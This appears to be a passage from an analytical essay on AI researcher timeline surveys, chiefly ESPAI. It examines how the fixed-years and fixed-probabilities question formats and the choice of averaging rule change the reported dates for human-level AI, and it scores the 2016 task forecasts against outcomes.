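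In ESPAI, anchoring on the supplied years would have only a small effect on the HLMI date. The middle year supplied is 20 years away, and the pooled fixed-probabilities date in 2023 was already 17 years away, so a pull toward 20 can't move it to 34. For FAOL, anchoring would work in the wrong direction. The median respondent who named years in 2016 expected a 50% chance after 90 years, so supplying years no later than 50 should have brought the date closer.

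Someone with no idea of the answer might spread probability evenly. The years 10, 20 and 40 divide the future into four intervals, and giving each 25% produces cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The average answers for HLMI in 2023 were lower, at 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%. If people treat "never" as a fifth possibility, an even split gives 20%, 40% and 60%, which is close to those averages. But people who spread probability evenly should do so for any event, and in the same survey the average probability for FAOL was only 24.7% at 50 years. So even spreading might have influenced the HLMI answers somewhat, but people were clearly responding to the event as well.

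People often round probabilities to 0%, 50% or 100%. Comerford and Robinson cite a US survey of older adults, the Health and Retirement Study, in which 43% of answers about living to 75 were one of those three numbers. Rounding makes individual answers less informative, but it can't easily create a gap as large as ESPAI's. Rounding to the nearest of the three moves an answer by at most 25 percentage points, up or down. The 2023 groups were about 20 points apart at year 17, so nearly everyone would have had to round down, and by close to the maximum. Some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea, but that would usually raise an average that is below 50%, making the forecast date earlier.

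Rounding may still depend on the wording. In Comerford and Robinson's study, 21 people treated living to 65 as certain, 18 by giving a 100% chance of being alive and only 3 by giving a 0% chance of being dead. If AI researchers are similarly reluctant to give 0%, their fixed-years answers will be a little too high and will imply dates that are a little too early, which would again work against the effect ESPAI found.

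People may also overstate very small probabilities because they don't think of going below 1% unless something reminds them that they can. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates saw example odds for rare events. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less susceptible because of their quantitative training. Where this problem arises, it would make fixed-years answers too high for remote events such as FAOL, so it can't explain why those answers were so low.

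The remaining explanation is that people adjust too little from the present. Someone asked to name a year may start from today, move forward until a year seems plausible, and stop there. If the range of plausible years is wide, they stop at its early end. If so, the years people name will be too early at every probability, and by more years for more distant events. This matches the direction of the effect in all three cases.

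The size of the effect also fits in places. For the 2016 narrow tasks, fixed-years respondents gave an average of 43% for the years that fixed-probabilities respondents put at 50%. If waiting times are exponential, people who named years chose dates about 19% closer to the present than the other group's probabilities implied. The 2016 regression put this figure at 29% for HLMI, with a wide margin of error that easily includes 19%. But stopping 19% too soon would lower the fixed-years average only to about 85% for years that the other group put at 90%, and the actual average was 63%. Noise in the answers explains part of the remaining difference, and ranges that were too narrow probably explain some of the rest. In 2023, the pooled HLMI date was half as far away when people named years, so the shortfall would have to be considerably larger than in 2016.

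None of this shows that the error comes from asking for years. People asked for a probability can start at 0% and stop too soon in the same way, which would make the fixed-years answers too late. Both explanations predict the same gap. Researchers could tell them apart by changing the starting point in each format, for example by having some people consider a very distant year first and work backward. If that changed the years people named but a similar change hardly affected their probabilities, the error would be mainly in the years.

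The fixed-probabilities question may also encourage early dates because it asks how many years it will take to reach a 90% chance of HLMI, which suggests that the chance will reach 90% at some point. A respondent with serious doubts can write "never", but may not think of it, or may set the doubts aside to answer the question as written. In the fixed-years format, the respondent can easily express the same doubts by giving a low probability. This difference would matter most at 90%, and it would add to the effect of stopping too soon.

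### Reading "within 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years"

Some people may misunderstand the fixed-years question. It asks for cumulative probabilities, so the answer for 20 years should include the chance that the event happens in the first 10. Suppose Gina thinks HLMI has a 5% chance of arriving in the next 10 years, 10% in the 10 years after that, and 25% in the following 20. Her answers should be 5%, 15% and 40%. If she thinks each question covers only the years after the previous question's period, she writes 5%, 10% and 25%, and the analysts conclude that she expects HLMI much later than she does.

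There are clear signs of this in the survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers with falling probabilities. They also removed 117 answers from 67 people (7 according to a later passage of their appendix) because the three probabilities added up to exactly 100% and the same person had given falling ones elsewhere. Someone who thinks the questions are about separate periods may well make the answers add up to 100%. In 2022, the same rules removed 92 and 27 answers respectively. In both rounds, the removed answers were less than 4% of all answers about dates.

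Some people who misread the question won't be caught by the rules. Gina's answers rise from 5% to 25% and add up to 40%, so they would stay in the data. The last period in the question is also longer than the others, which makes a misreader's answers more likely to rise. Misreaders who expect an event soon are much easier to catch. Someone who should answer 50%, 80% and 95% would instead write 50%, 30% and 15%, and the mistake is detectable because the numbers fall.

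Comerford and Robinson's participants had similar trouble. Of the 220 people who gave probabilities, 28 implied that they were more likely to be alive at an older age than at a younger one, and 24 of the 28 had the die-by wording. Some of those 24 may have given the chance of dying in each decade instead of the chance of dying by its end. Others may have lost track of the wording and given their chances of being alive.

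Still, misreading can explain only part of the gap. Call a person's probabilities for the three periods $a$, $b$ and $c$. The correct answers are $a$, $a+b$ and $a+b+c$, but a misreader writes $a$, $b$ and $c$. These answers stay in the data only if they never decrease over time, so $a \le b \le c$. Since the three add up to at most 100%, $a$ is at most a third. The misreader's answer for 20 years is therefore too low by $a$, which is at most 33 percentage points and is 5 for Gina.

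In 2023 the average fixed-years answer for HLMI at 20 years was 34.7%, while the fixed-probabilities group's forecast was already above 50%. Misreading could explain this gap of at least 15 points only if nearly half the fixed-years respondents misread the question and made the largest error that could go undetected under the rules. If their errors were like Gina's, the gap would be smaller than that even if every fixed-years respondent had misread the question.

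Misreading should also make no difference at the first supplied year, because "within 10 years" means the same as "between now and 10 years from now". Yet in 2016 the fixed-years medians were already lower at that year, at 55% instead of 90% for folding laundry and 5% instead of 10% for surgeons' work. Better wording, such as "at any time before 2043", would be worth using, but most of the format effect would probably remain.

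### Asking the same person both ways

When people answer in both formats, researchers can at least check whether the answers are consistent. Teppa and colleagues did this by grouping people by the ages they named. Dutch respondents who were 90% sure of living to 85 or beyond gave a 35.8% higher average rating for living to 85 than the rest did. With the live-to wording, the comparisons came out as expected for both Dutch and Australian respondents. The die-by wording gave less consistent results. Dutch people whose early age was 75 or later gave a 13.5% lower rating for living to 75 than the others, which is inconsistent with the ages they named, and the Australian answers showed no clear pattern at older ages.

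Teppa and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of answer are largely consistent, but they tested whether the same people are optimistic in both formats. Answers could be consistent in this sense even if everyone gave dates ten years later in one format than in the other. Stricter comparisons have found less consistency. Comerford and Robinson report that Wu and colleagues kept the live-to wording constant and found "very low consistency" between the life expectancies implied by people's probabilities and the ages they named.

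Answering in both formats may make people more consistent. Budescu and Du (2007) had accounting students forecast the prices of 40 stocks, both by producing ranges and by giving the probability that each price would be above $20. Their answers were about equally well calibrated in the two formats, unlike in the experiments by Klayman, Juslin and their colleagues. One possible reason is that the students could compare each answer with their earlier ones.

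But none of these studies showed people the conflict between their answers and asked them to resolve it. The Health and Retirement Study came closest, because it asked a follow-up question of people who put their chance of living to 75 at 50%. In 2006, only 37% of them confirmed that they thought they were equally likely to die before and after that age, and the rest had meant something else by 50%.

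Giving people information about longevity doesn't seem to narrow the gap between their answers to the live-to and die-by wordings. Teppa and colleagues told some respondents how long people of their age and sex tend to live, or how long a parent or grandparent had lived compared with others of the same generation. Among Australians, the gap in median age between the two wordings was 1.9 years before any information and between 3.2 and 4.7 years afterward. The groups differed in size and membership, so the gap may not really have grown.

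A survey of AI researchers could try reconciliation by collecting answers in one format, then the other, plotting both on one graph, and letting each respondent revise them. The order of the formats would have to be random, because people may just adjust their second set of answers to match the first. If most people moved their named years later regardless of the order, that would suggest that the fixed-probabilities format had led them to give earlier dates than they believed on reflection. If they mostly raised their probabilities, the fixed-years format would be the more likely source of the bias. If respondents kept changing their minds, that would be a reason to doubt that they had a settled forecast to begin with.

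## How the two effects combine in the reported date

In 2023, changing the question format while keeping the same averaging rule doubled the forecast time to a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 years to 34. Published dates are usually harder to compare because each format makes a different average convenient, so two surveys can differ in both format and averaging rule.

### Four dates from two people

Suppose Eve and Finn have the exponential forecasts with medians of 10 and 40 years, and give those medians when they name years. When they give probabilities for fixed years, they answer as if every date were twice as far away, so their medians become 20 and 80. (It doesn't matter here which answers are closer to what they believe.) The two formats and two averaging rules then produce four headline dates, in years from now:

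| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities format | 18.6 | 25 |
| Fixed-years format | 37.2 | 50 |

A team that takes the easy average in each format gets 25 years when Eve and Finn name years and 37.2 when they give probabilities. Those dates differ by a factor of only 1.5, although asking for probabilities doubles each person's answer, because the easy average gives the later of the two possible dates in the format with the earlier answers. A team that fits curves and takes the other average gets 18.6 years when they name years and 50 when they give probabilities, a factor of 2.7. Two teams could therefore survey the same two people and publish dates 12 or 31 years apart, and neither gap would be a fair measure of the format effect.

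The easy averages can also put the dates further apart than the format alone would. Suppose Finn is sure that nothing will happen for 30 years and after that has the same forecast as Eve. Averaging probabilities then gives 31.7 years, and averaging years gives 25. Doubling every answer turns these into 63.4 and 50. The easy averages are 25 and 63.4, and the other two are 31.7 and 50.

In each example the format doubles the date under both rules, and this has to happen whenever it stretches everyone's dates by the same factor. If all dates move $c$ times as far away, each person's probability at year $t$ is what it used to be at year $t/c$, so the average probability reaches 50% $c$ times later. An average of years also grows by a factor of $c$, because every year in it does, and so does a median. The headline date is therefore a product:

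$$T = T_0 \times c \times r,$$

where $T_0$ is the date from fixed-probabilities answers and averaged probabilities, $c$ is the stretch caused by the format, and $r$ is the ratio between the two rules. In the table, $18.6 \times 2 \times 1.34 = 50$.

The ratio between the two rules' results is 1.34 in both rows, but the gap between them is 6.4 years in the top row and 12.8 in the bottom row. A reader who compares only the gaps could easily conclude by mistake that the choice of rule matters more in the fixed-years format. If the format had added 10 years to every date, the gap would have stayed at 6.4 years.

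The format and the averaging method truly interact only if the format changes the shape of people's curves or the distance between them. Suppose the format doubles Finn's dates but leaves Eve's alone, perhaps because people stretch only distant dates. Averaging years then moves the headline date from 25 to 45, which is 80% later, while averaging probabilities moves it from 18.6 to 24.1, only 30% later. Two analysts with the same answers would report very different format effects if one averaged years and the other averaged probabilities. The format could also widen everyone's curve without moving anyone's median. The average of the medians would then show no format effect, but the date from averaged probabilities could still change.

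### Real answers in both formats

The 2023 HLMI answers, which Adamczewski tabulates before any curve fitting, make it possible to check how close the real format effect is to a simple stretch. These are the answers from respondents who named years:

| Probability of HLMI | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.2 years | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% | 1,310 years | 7 | 20 | 50 |
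| 90% | 457,000 years | 15 | 50 | 100 |

And these are from respondents who gave probabilities:

| Years from 2023 | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 34.7% | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| 40 | 54.6% | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The median respondent reached 50% at 20 years in one format and at 40 years in the other. The 10% point also doubled, from 5 years to 10.

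The tables allow a few more comparisons, because the counting argument that makes the median the same in both directions works for any rank. Someone whose forecast is earlier than most of the group's gives a low number of years or a high probability, depending on the question, so the 15th percentile of the years corresponds to the 85th percentile of the probabilities.

| Rank of respondent | Probability | Date in fixed-probabilities format | Date in fixed-years format | Ratio |
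|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (15% expect HLMI sooner) | 50% | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Early | 90% | 15 | about 35 | 2.3 |
| Middle | 10% | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Middle | 50% | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Late (15% expect HLMI later) | 10% | 20 | 40 | 2 |

The figure of 35 is a linear interpolation between two answers, and all the ratios are rough because people favor round numbers. Still, doubling describes the HLMI answers fairly well, except at the early end, where the 50% dates are closer together. A 2019 survey also found an effect of similar size. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that fixed-probabilities respondents gave timelines 57% shorter, so the fixed-years dates were about 2.3 times as far away. In a model that also included demographics, question format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

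With a stretch of this kind, the format effect should be about the same under any rule, and for HLMI it is:

| | Averaging probabilities (fitted curves) | Median pooling (raw answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities format | 17 | 20 |
| Fixed-years format | 34 | 40 |

The format doubles the wait until the reported date in both columns, and the median wait is 18% longer than the average in both rows. The match is this exact partly by luck, because the medians are round numbers. But the table is a realistic version of Eve and Finn's. A team that asked for years and published the median would have announced 2043, and one that asked for probabilities and averaged them would have announced 2057. If the first team had used the average and the second the median, they would have announced 2040 and 2063.

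A simple stretch doesn't fit FAOL as well. Near the early end of that group, people put the 10% point at 10 years in both formats. They put the 50% point at 20 years when they named years, but a straight line between the fixed-years answers reaches 50% at about 40 years. So for these people, the fixed-years format flattened the curve, leaving the 10% date unchanged and roughly doubling the time to the 50% date.

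### How the difference can change sign

In the raw HLMI answers, using means instead of medians reverses the effect of the question format. People who named years put the 50% point at 1,310 years on average, while the average probability from people who gave probabilities reaches 50% at about 35 years. Asking for years therefore makes the forecast date nearly 1,300 years later when answers are combined by mean, but 20 years earlier when they are combined by median.

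The mean of 1,310 years must come from very large numbers that respondents actually wrote, not from answers of "never". Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years, so with 875 respondents, a single "never" would have raised the mean by about 114,000 years. A mean of 1,310 implies a total of only about 1.1 million years, and one answer of a million years would be enough to produce it. The "never" answers do explain the 90% row, where four of them would produce the mean of 457,000.

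The reversal compares an average of years with an average of probabilities, so it isn't strictly a format effect. A strict comparison would need an average of years for the fixed-years group too. Many people in that group were still below 50% at year 40, so analysts would have to extrapolate their dates, and someone who gave 0% for every year could be assigned almost any date. That average might well be even larger than 1,310. The reversal is still a practical danger, because each average is the one a team could calculate from its raw answers without fitting a curve.

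A milder version of the problem appears in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which reports forecasts from AI researchers and the public of when an AI system with subjective experience will exist. The median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034 when asked for a probability, and named 2050 when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%. Respondents also guessed these medians. Researchers' mean guess for the probability was 44%, so they thought their colleagues expected such a system sooner than those colleagues actually did. Their mean guess for the year was 2074, so they seemed to think their colleagues expected it later, but their median guess was 2050, which was correct. The mean and median differed this much even though the analysis excluded every answer of 9999 or later. Whether researchers misjudge each other, and in which direction, therefore depends on the format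 and on the choice between mean and median.

The format can also determine whether an averaging rule works at all. Some forecasting researchers recommend the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds, multiplies the $k$ people's odds together and takes the $k$th root. It responds strongly to extreme forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to about 3.2%, but 0.1% and 10% combine to about 1%, while the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. A single answer of 0% makes the whole result 0%, and in the fixed-years format at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI a 0% chance within 10 years. Fixed-probabilities respondents never have to state a 0%, since the question supplies 10%, 50% and 90%, but their fitted curves can still come indistinguishably close to 0% or 100%.

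Adamczewski tried limiting how extreme each person's odds could be before combining them. With a limit of about 1 to 10, the result roughly matched the ordinary average of probabilities. He finds that limit too severe, partly because the fixed-probabilities question asks people about 10% and 90%, and it would be odd to ask for those levels and then distrust anything more extreme.

### Putting both formats into one curve

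ESPAI's headline date comes from what AI Impacts calls the "aggregate forecast", a single curve that combines both formats. For example, we can treat Eve's and Finn's answers in both formats as forecasts from four people, with medians of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years. Averaging the four sets of probabilities gives a date 26.2 years away, and averaging the years gives 37.5.

With averaged probabilities, the two formats alone gave 18.6 and 37.2 years, and the combined date falls slightly before their midpoint of 27.9. This is because the earlier curves are steeper around that point and raise the average faster than the later ones hold it down. ESPAI's combined curve also crosses 50% before the midpoint, at 24 years, whereas the midpoint of 17 and 34 is 25.5.

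Combining the formats also widens the forecast. When probabilities are averaged within either format alone, the 90% year is about 38 times as far away as the 10% year. In the combined curve, it is about 42 times as far away. The increase is modest because Eve's and Finn's forecasts were already far apart and very uncertain. If forecasters agreed closely and had narrow curves, the format effect could account for most of the combined spread.

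This makes disagreement harder to interpret. In the example, the format accounts for a fifth of the variance between people's medians in the combined group, if distances are measured in doublings. An analyst who reported the share of uncertainty due to disagreement, as LEAP's researchers do, would count that fifth as a difference of opinion between experts. Adamczewski's plot of the range of opinion shows the middle half of experts giving probabilities between 1% and 60% for automation by 2048. In a footnote, he concedes that part of this width comes from sensitivity to the wording, and that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

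His recommended curve makes several changes, so its date needs careful interpretation. He combines the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, uses the median instead of the mean, and fits curves that pass through every answer. He still includes answers from both question formats.

| Pooled curve, 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
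| FAOL, averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median pooling | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the FAOL date, slightly later than the 2110 in Adamczewski's table.)

A forum post in January 2025 shared these results under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* The date moved from 2047 to 2073, and at least ten of those 26 years, possibly most, come from adding the FAOL answers rather than from using the median. For HLMI alone, the median respondent reached 50% in 2043 in one format and in 2063 in the other. The median of the two groups combined has to lie between those years, which is at least ten years before 2073. No respondents changed their minds, since all three curves use answers from the same survey.

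The median's effect on the spread is clearer. Its curve takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, even though it also includes the much later FAOL answers. With averaged probabilities, the same climb takes 79 years for HLMI and nearly 800 for FAOL. An average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents stay close to 0%, however certain everyone else is. The median passes 80% as soon as half the respondents do. A reader who wants to know when a typical respondent becomes confident may prefer the median, but it hides the respondents who stay close to 0%, a large minority on this question.

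### One date or two

AI Impacts defends asking several versions of a question as a way to reduce the problem of inconsistent answers. Earlier rounds of its survey showed that the wording mattered, so later rounds kept all the versions. In 2016 the team also used a third method to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, which didn't ask respondents for a forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and the analysts extrapolated from their answers. In 2023 the median extrapolation was 19 years. Grace and colleagues call this very rough, partly because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

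Giving the formats equal weight hedges between them when nobody knows which is more accurate. It also makes the result hard to manipulate, because the team can't choose the format that gives the more exciting date.

But averaging two biased answers removes the bias only if one is too early and the other too late. If people's considered view is closer to 15 years, both formats gave dates that were too late, and the combined answer of 24 years is further off than the 17 years from the fixed-probabilities format. Also, neither group gave the combined date as its forecast.

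Adamczewski's case for combining is more practical. He thinks people will end up repeating a single number whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets readers pick the one they like. As evidence, he looks at how articles cite the HLMI and FAOL dates, which ESPAI reports separately. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two results. That is a small sample, but six of the seven gave only HLMI, and the other gave both.

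He adds that anyone who objects to combining HLMI with FAOL should, to be consistent, also object to combining the two formats, as ESPAI routinely does. The objection to combining HLMI with FAOL is stronger, though, because respondents may well have pictured two different events, while the two formats definitely concern the same one.

ESPAI also reports some results separately for each format. The 2025 paper gives the 17 and 34 years in its text and plots both HLMI curves in an appendix, but combines the formats in every other result on timing.

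Adamczewski agrees that separate results should be available too, so the dispute is over what to put in the headline. The combined date works well for tracking change between rounds, as long as the mix of formats stays the same. It works less well as a statement of what researchers believe, and it tends to be quoted without the separate results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2047 as the survey's "median estimate" and includes a separate warning that different framings produce substantially different results. Readers can't tell from the review that the difference in this survey is 17 years. They may also take "median estimate" to mean the median researcher's answer, which was 2043 or 2063 depending on the format. Writing "2047 (2040 when respondents named years, 2057 when they gave probabilities)" would fix most of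 these problems.

### Comparing surveys that used different formats

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that many later surveys use for comparison. It had 170 responses from four groups, and it used the fixed-probabilities format. Respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 for each probability, or ticked a box marked "never". These are the years for a 50% chance:

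| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2040 | 2073 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 2092 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2050 | 2097 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 2050 | 2072 |
| Everyone | 2040 | 2081 |

Everyone here answered in the same format, but the choice between median and mean still moves the overall date by 41 years. It also changes the order of the groups. The most cited authors have the joint latest date by the median and the earliest by the mean. The same answers could therefore be used to argue either that leading researchers are more cautious than enthusiasts for general AI or that they aren't.

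The 2016 ESPAI is the natural comparison, because AI Impacts modelled the survey's HLMI question on Müller and Bostrom's. The fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI gave a median of 2057, 17 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Both dates are medians of answers to fixed-probabilities questions, so neither the question format nor the averaging rule can explain the gap. Using ESPAI's combined date of 2061 would widen the gap to 21 years. Comparing 2061 with Müller and Bostrom's mean of 2081 would instead make the ESPAI researchers look 20 years more optimistic.

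Matching the format and the rule removes two explanations for the gap, but the 17 years that remain don't show that opinion had moved, because the surveys also differed in their definitions and respondents. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", while ESPAI required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised.

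Another difference is that Müller and Bostrom's survey had a "never" box, which 28 people (16.5%) ticked for the 90% question. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents had to type "never" into a field meant for a number, and the mean of 457,000 years implies that only about four of 875 did so. The surveys were a decade apart and asked about different events, so the gap can't all be attributed to the box, but its size suggests that people are much more likely to say "never" when they see it as an option.

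Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians and means. This hardly affects the 50% median, because only seven people answered "never" there, but it matters more at 90%, where 28 people did. If those 28 count as later than everyone who named a year, the middle respondent moves to about the 60th percentile of the named years, so the reported median of 2075 is too early. The mean depends far more on how "never" is treated. If Müller and Bostrom had replaced it with 100,000,000 years, as ESPAI later did, the seven answers at 50% would have put the mean about four million years away. Gruetzemacher and colleagues read forecasts of more than 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of their 164 respondents gave at least one. They pooled forecasts by median, so the exact number of years was unimportant.

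*Forecasting AI Progress* compares the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 people who received the same format both times, to see whether individuals had changed their minds. Their forecasts moved later, while the overall 2019 results were consistent with those of 2016. If some of the 49 had switched formats, the switch could have doubled or halved their dates and easily hidden any real change.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used both formats, but for different events. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe two of the questions. One gave the years 2030, 2050 and 2100 and asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by each year that AGI exists. The other asked for percentiles of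 the date when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test.

| | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | By 2100 | 50% date on a straight line | Median date for the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2077 | 2060 |
| Experts | 45.5% | 85% | 2056 | 2046 |

The question that supplied years gave later dates in both groups, by 17 and 10 years. This matches the direction of the format effect, and the size is plausible too. But Bostrom might want more than four tests before affirming that AGI exists, and the tournament offers a good reason not to underrate such differences in definition. In a survey afterward, superforecasters gave a median probability of 13% for AGI by 2070, with AGI now defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly. Those in the survey who had also answered the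 Bostrom question had given a 21% probability that he would affirm AGI by 2050. Both questions supplied the year, and the later one allowed 20 more years, yet its probability was lower, so a change of definition can evidently outweigh a change of format.

Agreement between surveys can be misleading in the same way. Hadshar lists several 50% dates for advanced AI that are close together: 2060 from the tournament's superforecasters, 2060 from the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, 2061 from the first ESPAI and 2068 from Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The 2019 survey and the first ESPAI combined both formats, while the superforecasters and Gruetzemacher's respondents named years. Gruetzemacher's date also came from median pooling. The most comparable figure from the first ESPAI is its fixed-probabilities median of 2057, which widens the gap between those two surveys from 7 years to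 11.

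## Which format and which rule have been more accurate

In their January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote of the two question formats that "we do not know if one framing is more accurate than the other". One way to find out is to wait until the forecasts can be checked. The 2016 survey asked about 32 narrow tasks. Respondents expected most of them within about ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026.

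### Scoring the 2016 task forecasts

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the first survey, Levermore (2023) checked which of its 32 tasks labs had done, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year of deciding to. Levermore therefore scored the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, and counted a task as feasible by then if a lab had publicly done it by February 2023. He counted 10 tasks as done, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The experts' median answers implied about nine.

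He used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and random guesses score 0.33 on average.

Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the fixed-years answers started at ten years, which was still more than three years off. He needed probabilities for five and a half years, but few people had named exactly that number. He therefore used the highest of the three levels (10%, 50% and 90%) for which the median answer was five and a half years or less, or 10% if there was none. For transcribing speech, the median answers were 5 years for 10% and 10 years for 50%, so he scored the forecast as 10%.

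The score was 0.21. He then recalculated it as if everyone had given earlier or later dates:

| Change to every forecast date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |

Randomly swapping the forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first. They underestimated progress in text and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics.

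The original dates scored best, which suggests that by 2023 the forecasts were not too late overall. But the rounding exaggerates how sharply the score worsens on either side. Several medians were exactly five years, so a 20% shift moves them past five and a half years and lowers the forecast from 50% to 10%. The rounding has less effect on the 0.21 itself, because drawing straight lines between the median answers gives 0.22.

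The verdicts on which tasks had been achieved affect the score more. Six tasks that Levermore scored as 10% forecasts were judged to have been achieved, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty. They include transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and explaining a computer's moves in a game. Reversing any one of these six verdicts would change the score by 0.025.

### Would the fixed-years answers have done worse?

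One reader of these results suggested scoring the fixed-years answers too, by assuming that each task had the same chance of becoming feasible every year until it did. The reader expected a worse score, because answers in this format are usually later. If the median probability for ten years is $P$, the probability for five and a half years is

$$1-(1-P)^{0.55}.$$

For transcribing speech, $P$ is 65%, so the formula gives 44%. Applying the formula to the medians that AI Impacts published for all 32 tasks, and keeping Levermore's verdicts, gives a score of 0.20. Drawing a straight line from zero to each ten-year answer instead gives the same score.

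The fixed-years answers scored better by only 0.01, which is less than the effect of changing one verdict, so the result is best treated as a tie. They gave higher probabilities to six of the ten tasks that had happened, including transcribing speech, which helped their score. But they also gave higher probabilities to most of the tasks that hadn't happened, such as reading aloud like a voice actor, which hurt it.

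Now that the ten years are up, nobody needs to fill in the fixed-years answers. The remaining difficulty is deciding which of the 22 tasks that Levermore marked as not done have since become feasible. The two extreme assumptions give opposite results (with his rounding rule for the fixed-probabilities answers):

| Brier score at ten years | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
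| Only the 10 tasks done by 2023 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| All 32 tasks, if none of the other 22 became feasible | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| All 32 tasks, if all of the other 22 did | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The two formats would be equally accurate if AI could do about eight of the 22 tasks, assuming those eight are typical. AI can probably do more than that, but many of the tasks that are easiest to judge don't favor either format. Both formats gave a 50% chance of AI translating as well as an untrained bilingual person and of it reading aloud like a voice actor, so counting these tasks as done affects the accuracy of both formats equally.

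The tasks that matter most are those on which the two groups disagreed. People who named years put phone banking at 90% within ten years, while people who gave probabilities put it at 40%. The figures were also 90% and 40% for beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and 50% and 10% for beating the best Go players after only as many practice games as a human plays. These tasks are hard to judge. In phone banking, the machine must annoy customers no more than human operators do, and few labs have much reason to restrict a Go program to a human's number of games. A task also counts as feasible in the summer of 2026 if a lab could do it by the summer of 2027.

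### The mathematics milestones

Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. The 2023 survey's pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2045 and of solving a long-standing open problem by 2050. Grace and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before either.

The open-problem question is about when a system given a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how well computers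 can approximate hard optimisation problems, came in October, and Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses it in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, also with AI.

The first of these proofs came less than three years after the survey. The task may have been feasible earlier, since the definition gives labs a year to carry it out.

The theorem-proving question is harder to judge. It requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The first part looks satisfied, since OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6 (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*). But the best-known proofs of 2026 settled questions people had already asked. A strict judge could say that AI has solved a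 famous open problem but not yet met the theorem-proving milestone, although the survey's forecast for theorem proving was five years earlier than its forecast for the open problem.

In 2016, the median person who named years gave theorem proving a 10% chance within ten years, and the median person who gave probabilities said 5%. If the milestone counts as met, both formats did very badly, with Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.90. The arrival of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys made no visible difference to the fixed-probabilities answers. Their average date for 50%, with extreme answers trimmed, moved by about a month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly seven years in each direction.

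The survey first asked about famous open problems in 2023, and the published forecast of 27 years combines both formats. For HLMI, the two formats gave 17 and 34 years, and the combined forecast was 24. If the open-problem forecast split in the same proportions, the separate figures would be about 19 and 38 years, or 2042 and 2061. This is a rough guess, because the gap between formats was smaller for most narrow tasks, but even the earlier date would be 16 years too late.

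### When nearly every forecast is too late

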